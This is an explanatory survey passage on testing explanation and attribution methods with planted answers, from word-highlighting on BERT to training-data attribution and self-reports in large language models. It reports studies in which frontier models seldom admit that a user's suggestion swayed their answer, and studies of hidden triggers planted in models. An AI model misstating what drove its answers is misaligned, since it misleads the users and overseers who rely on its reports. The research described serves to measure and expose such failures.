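Swapping a few words for synonyms may change the model's reasoning, so a changed explanation doesn't by itself show that the explanation method is unreliable, although some tests count it as evidence of that. Ju and colleagues used an extract-then-classify model, in which they could see which words the classifier received. For 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences, they could change about 10% of the words and have the model give the same label from a completely different selection of words.

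Planted tests avoid these traps because they score an explanation without deleting words or comparing paraphrases. The right answer comes from the training data and a check on the model, so the tests depend on that check. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, group planted datasets with other tests that compare an explanation with what researchers expect, and warn that such tests can fail a correct explanation if the model works in an unexpected way. Wang and Wang changed a simple digit classifier so that a corner pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. Its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of explanations whose top pixel fell on the digit dropped from 100% to 0%, although the explanations described the model's calculation exactly. The example is somewhat artificial, because a pixel that raises every score equally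 doesn't affect which digit the model chooses.

A more serious objection is that success on a planted token may not carry over to ordinary text. A planted token decides the answer by itself, while the evidence in a real review is often spread over many words that each contribute a little. A method could be excellent at finding one decisive token and poor at dividing credit among 20 weak clues. In the LSTM results, a method already fails when the rule depends on two tokens instead of one. When the evidence is spread out, there may also be no single correct ranking of the words to plant.

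To move closer to mixed evidence, Zhou and colleagues scrambled fewer of the labels on their bird photographs, which made the birds themselves informative again. They calculated that, for a near-perfect model, Shapley values should give the planted mark at least $1.5-r$ of the credit, where $r$ is the fraction of labels left unchanged. If $r$ is 0.8, the mark should get at least 70%. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but only its scores for watermarks fell as expected when $r$ increased. Its scores for the other marks didn't.

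The best defence of planted tests is that failing an easy case is informative even if passing it isn't. Zhou and colleagues compare them to the unit tests programmers use to check small pieces of code. If a method can't find the one token that decides the label, a developer has little reason to trust it on a subtler problem. This inference can fail, because a planted token can make a model so certain that its output levels off, which can make some gradient methods perform poorly and may happen less with ordinary text. But the length of the gradient worked well on BERT under the same conditions.

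Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, a developer train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and try the planned method on it. This took little computation for models like BERT, since all the experiments by Bastings and colleagues took 35 hours on specialised chips. It takes more for a large language model, and the method is still being tested on a different model from the one in use.

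### Planted answers in large language models

Recent work has planted answers in much larger models, though often to test something other than highlights on input words. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) is the closest to the earlier tests. It rates the importance of input tokens in models up to Llama-3.1-70B. On a curated dataset that mixes relevant tokens with distractors, gradient and attention methods got negative scores for identifying the relevant ones, while the paper's own method scored at least 4.2 on every model. This is consistent with attention's poor results on beer reviews, but the paper introduces both the method and the test, so the size of the lead needs independent confirmation.

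Other researchers plant information to test training-data attribution, which looks for the training examples behind an output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, which the models could have learned only from certain documents. Methods did worse when several documents contained the same fact or when other documents used similar wording. Although this task differs from marking input words, the result supports the worry that methods struggle when evidence is redundant.

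*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a trigger that changed a model's behaviour only under certain conditions. TracIn, a gradient-based method, recovered the responsible training examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.872 when it was used to explain the model's raw score for the answer, but only 0.481 when it was used to explain the loss on the response. As with BERT, the result depended heavily on a setting that papers might mention only in passing.

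Attribution can also give a high score to something that contributes to the output without controlling it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a hidden trigger made a model continue in French, and the researchers used gradients to rank its internal features. Some features in late layers ranked high because they helped produce the French words, even when changing them didn't control the planted behaviour. The paper therefore treats attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that change the features directly.

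### Checking what a model says it relied on

Users can also ask a language model what influenced its answer. Tests of these self-reports don't evaluate saliency scores, but they similarly change the model's input and check whether its answer changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a second language model rewrite questions to change one concept while keeping the text realistic. They then compared the concepts that affected the tested model's answers with those its explanations implied were important.

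*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models admit to following a user's suggestion. Each model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, then stated in a final line what it had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave that answer at most once in those four tries.

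Eleven frontier models had a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. This score is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. Nine of the models credited between 1% and 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of them, but also 23% of the non-influential ones, which gives (0.55 + 0.77)/2, or 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the non-influential ones, so whether it credited a suggestion was little indication of whether the suggestion had influenced it.

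Fine-tuning four smaller open models on statements corrected by the removal test raised their balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning left the balanced accuracy of the statement in its final answer at 0.50.

The scores used to check self-reports need testing too. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted the right answer by editing a language model, then built pairs of written explanations in which one was faithful and the other wasn't. They checked whether existing faithfulness metrics scored the faithful one higher. Each metric they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.
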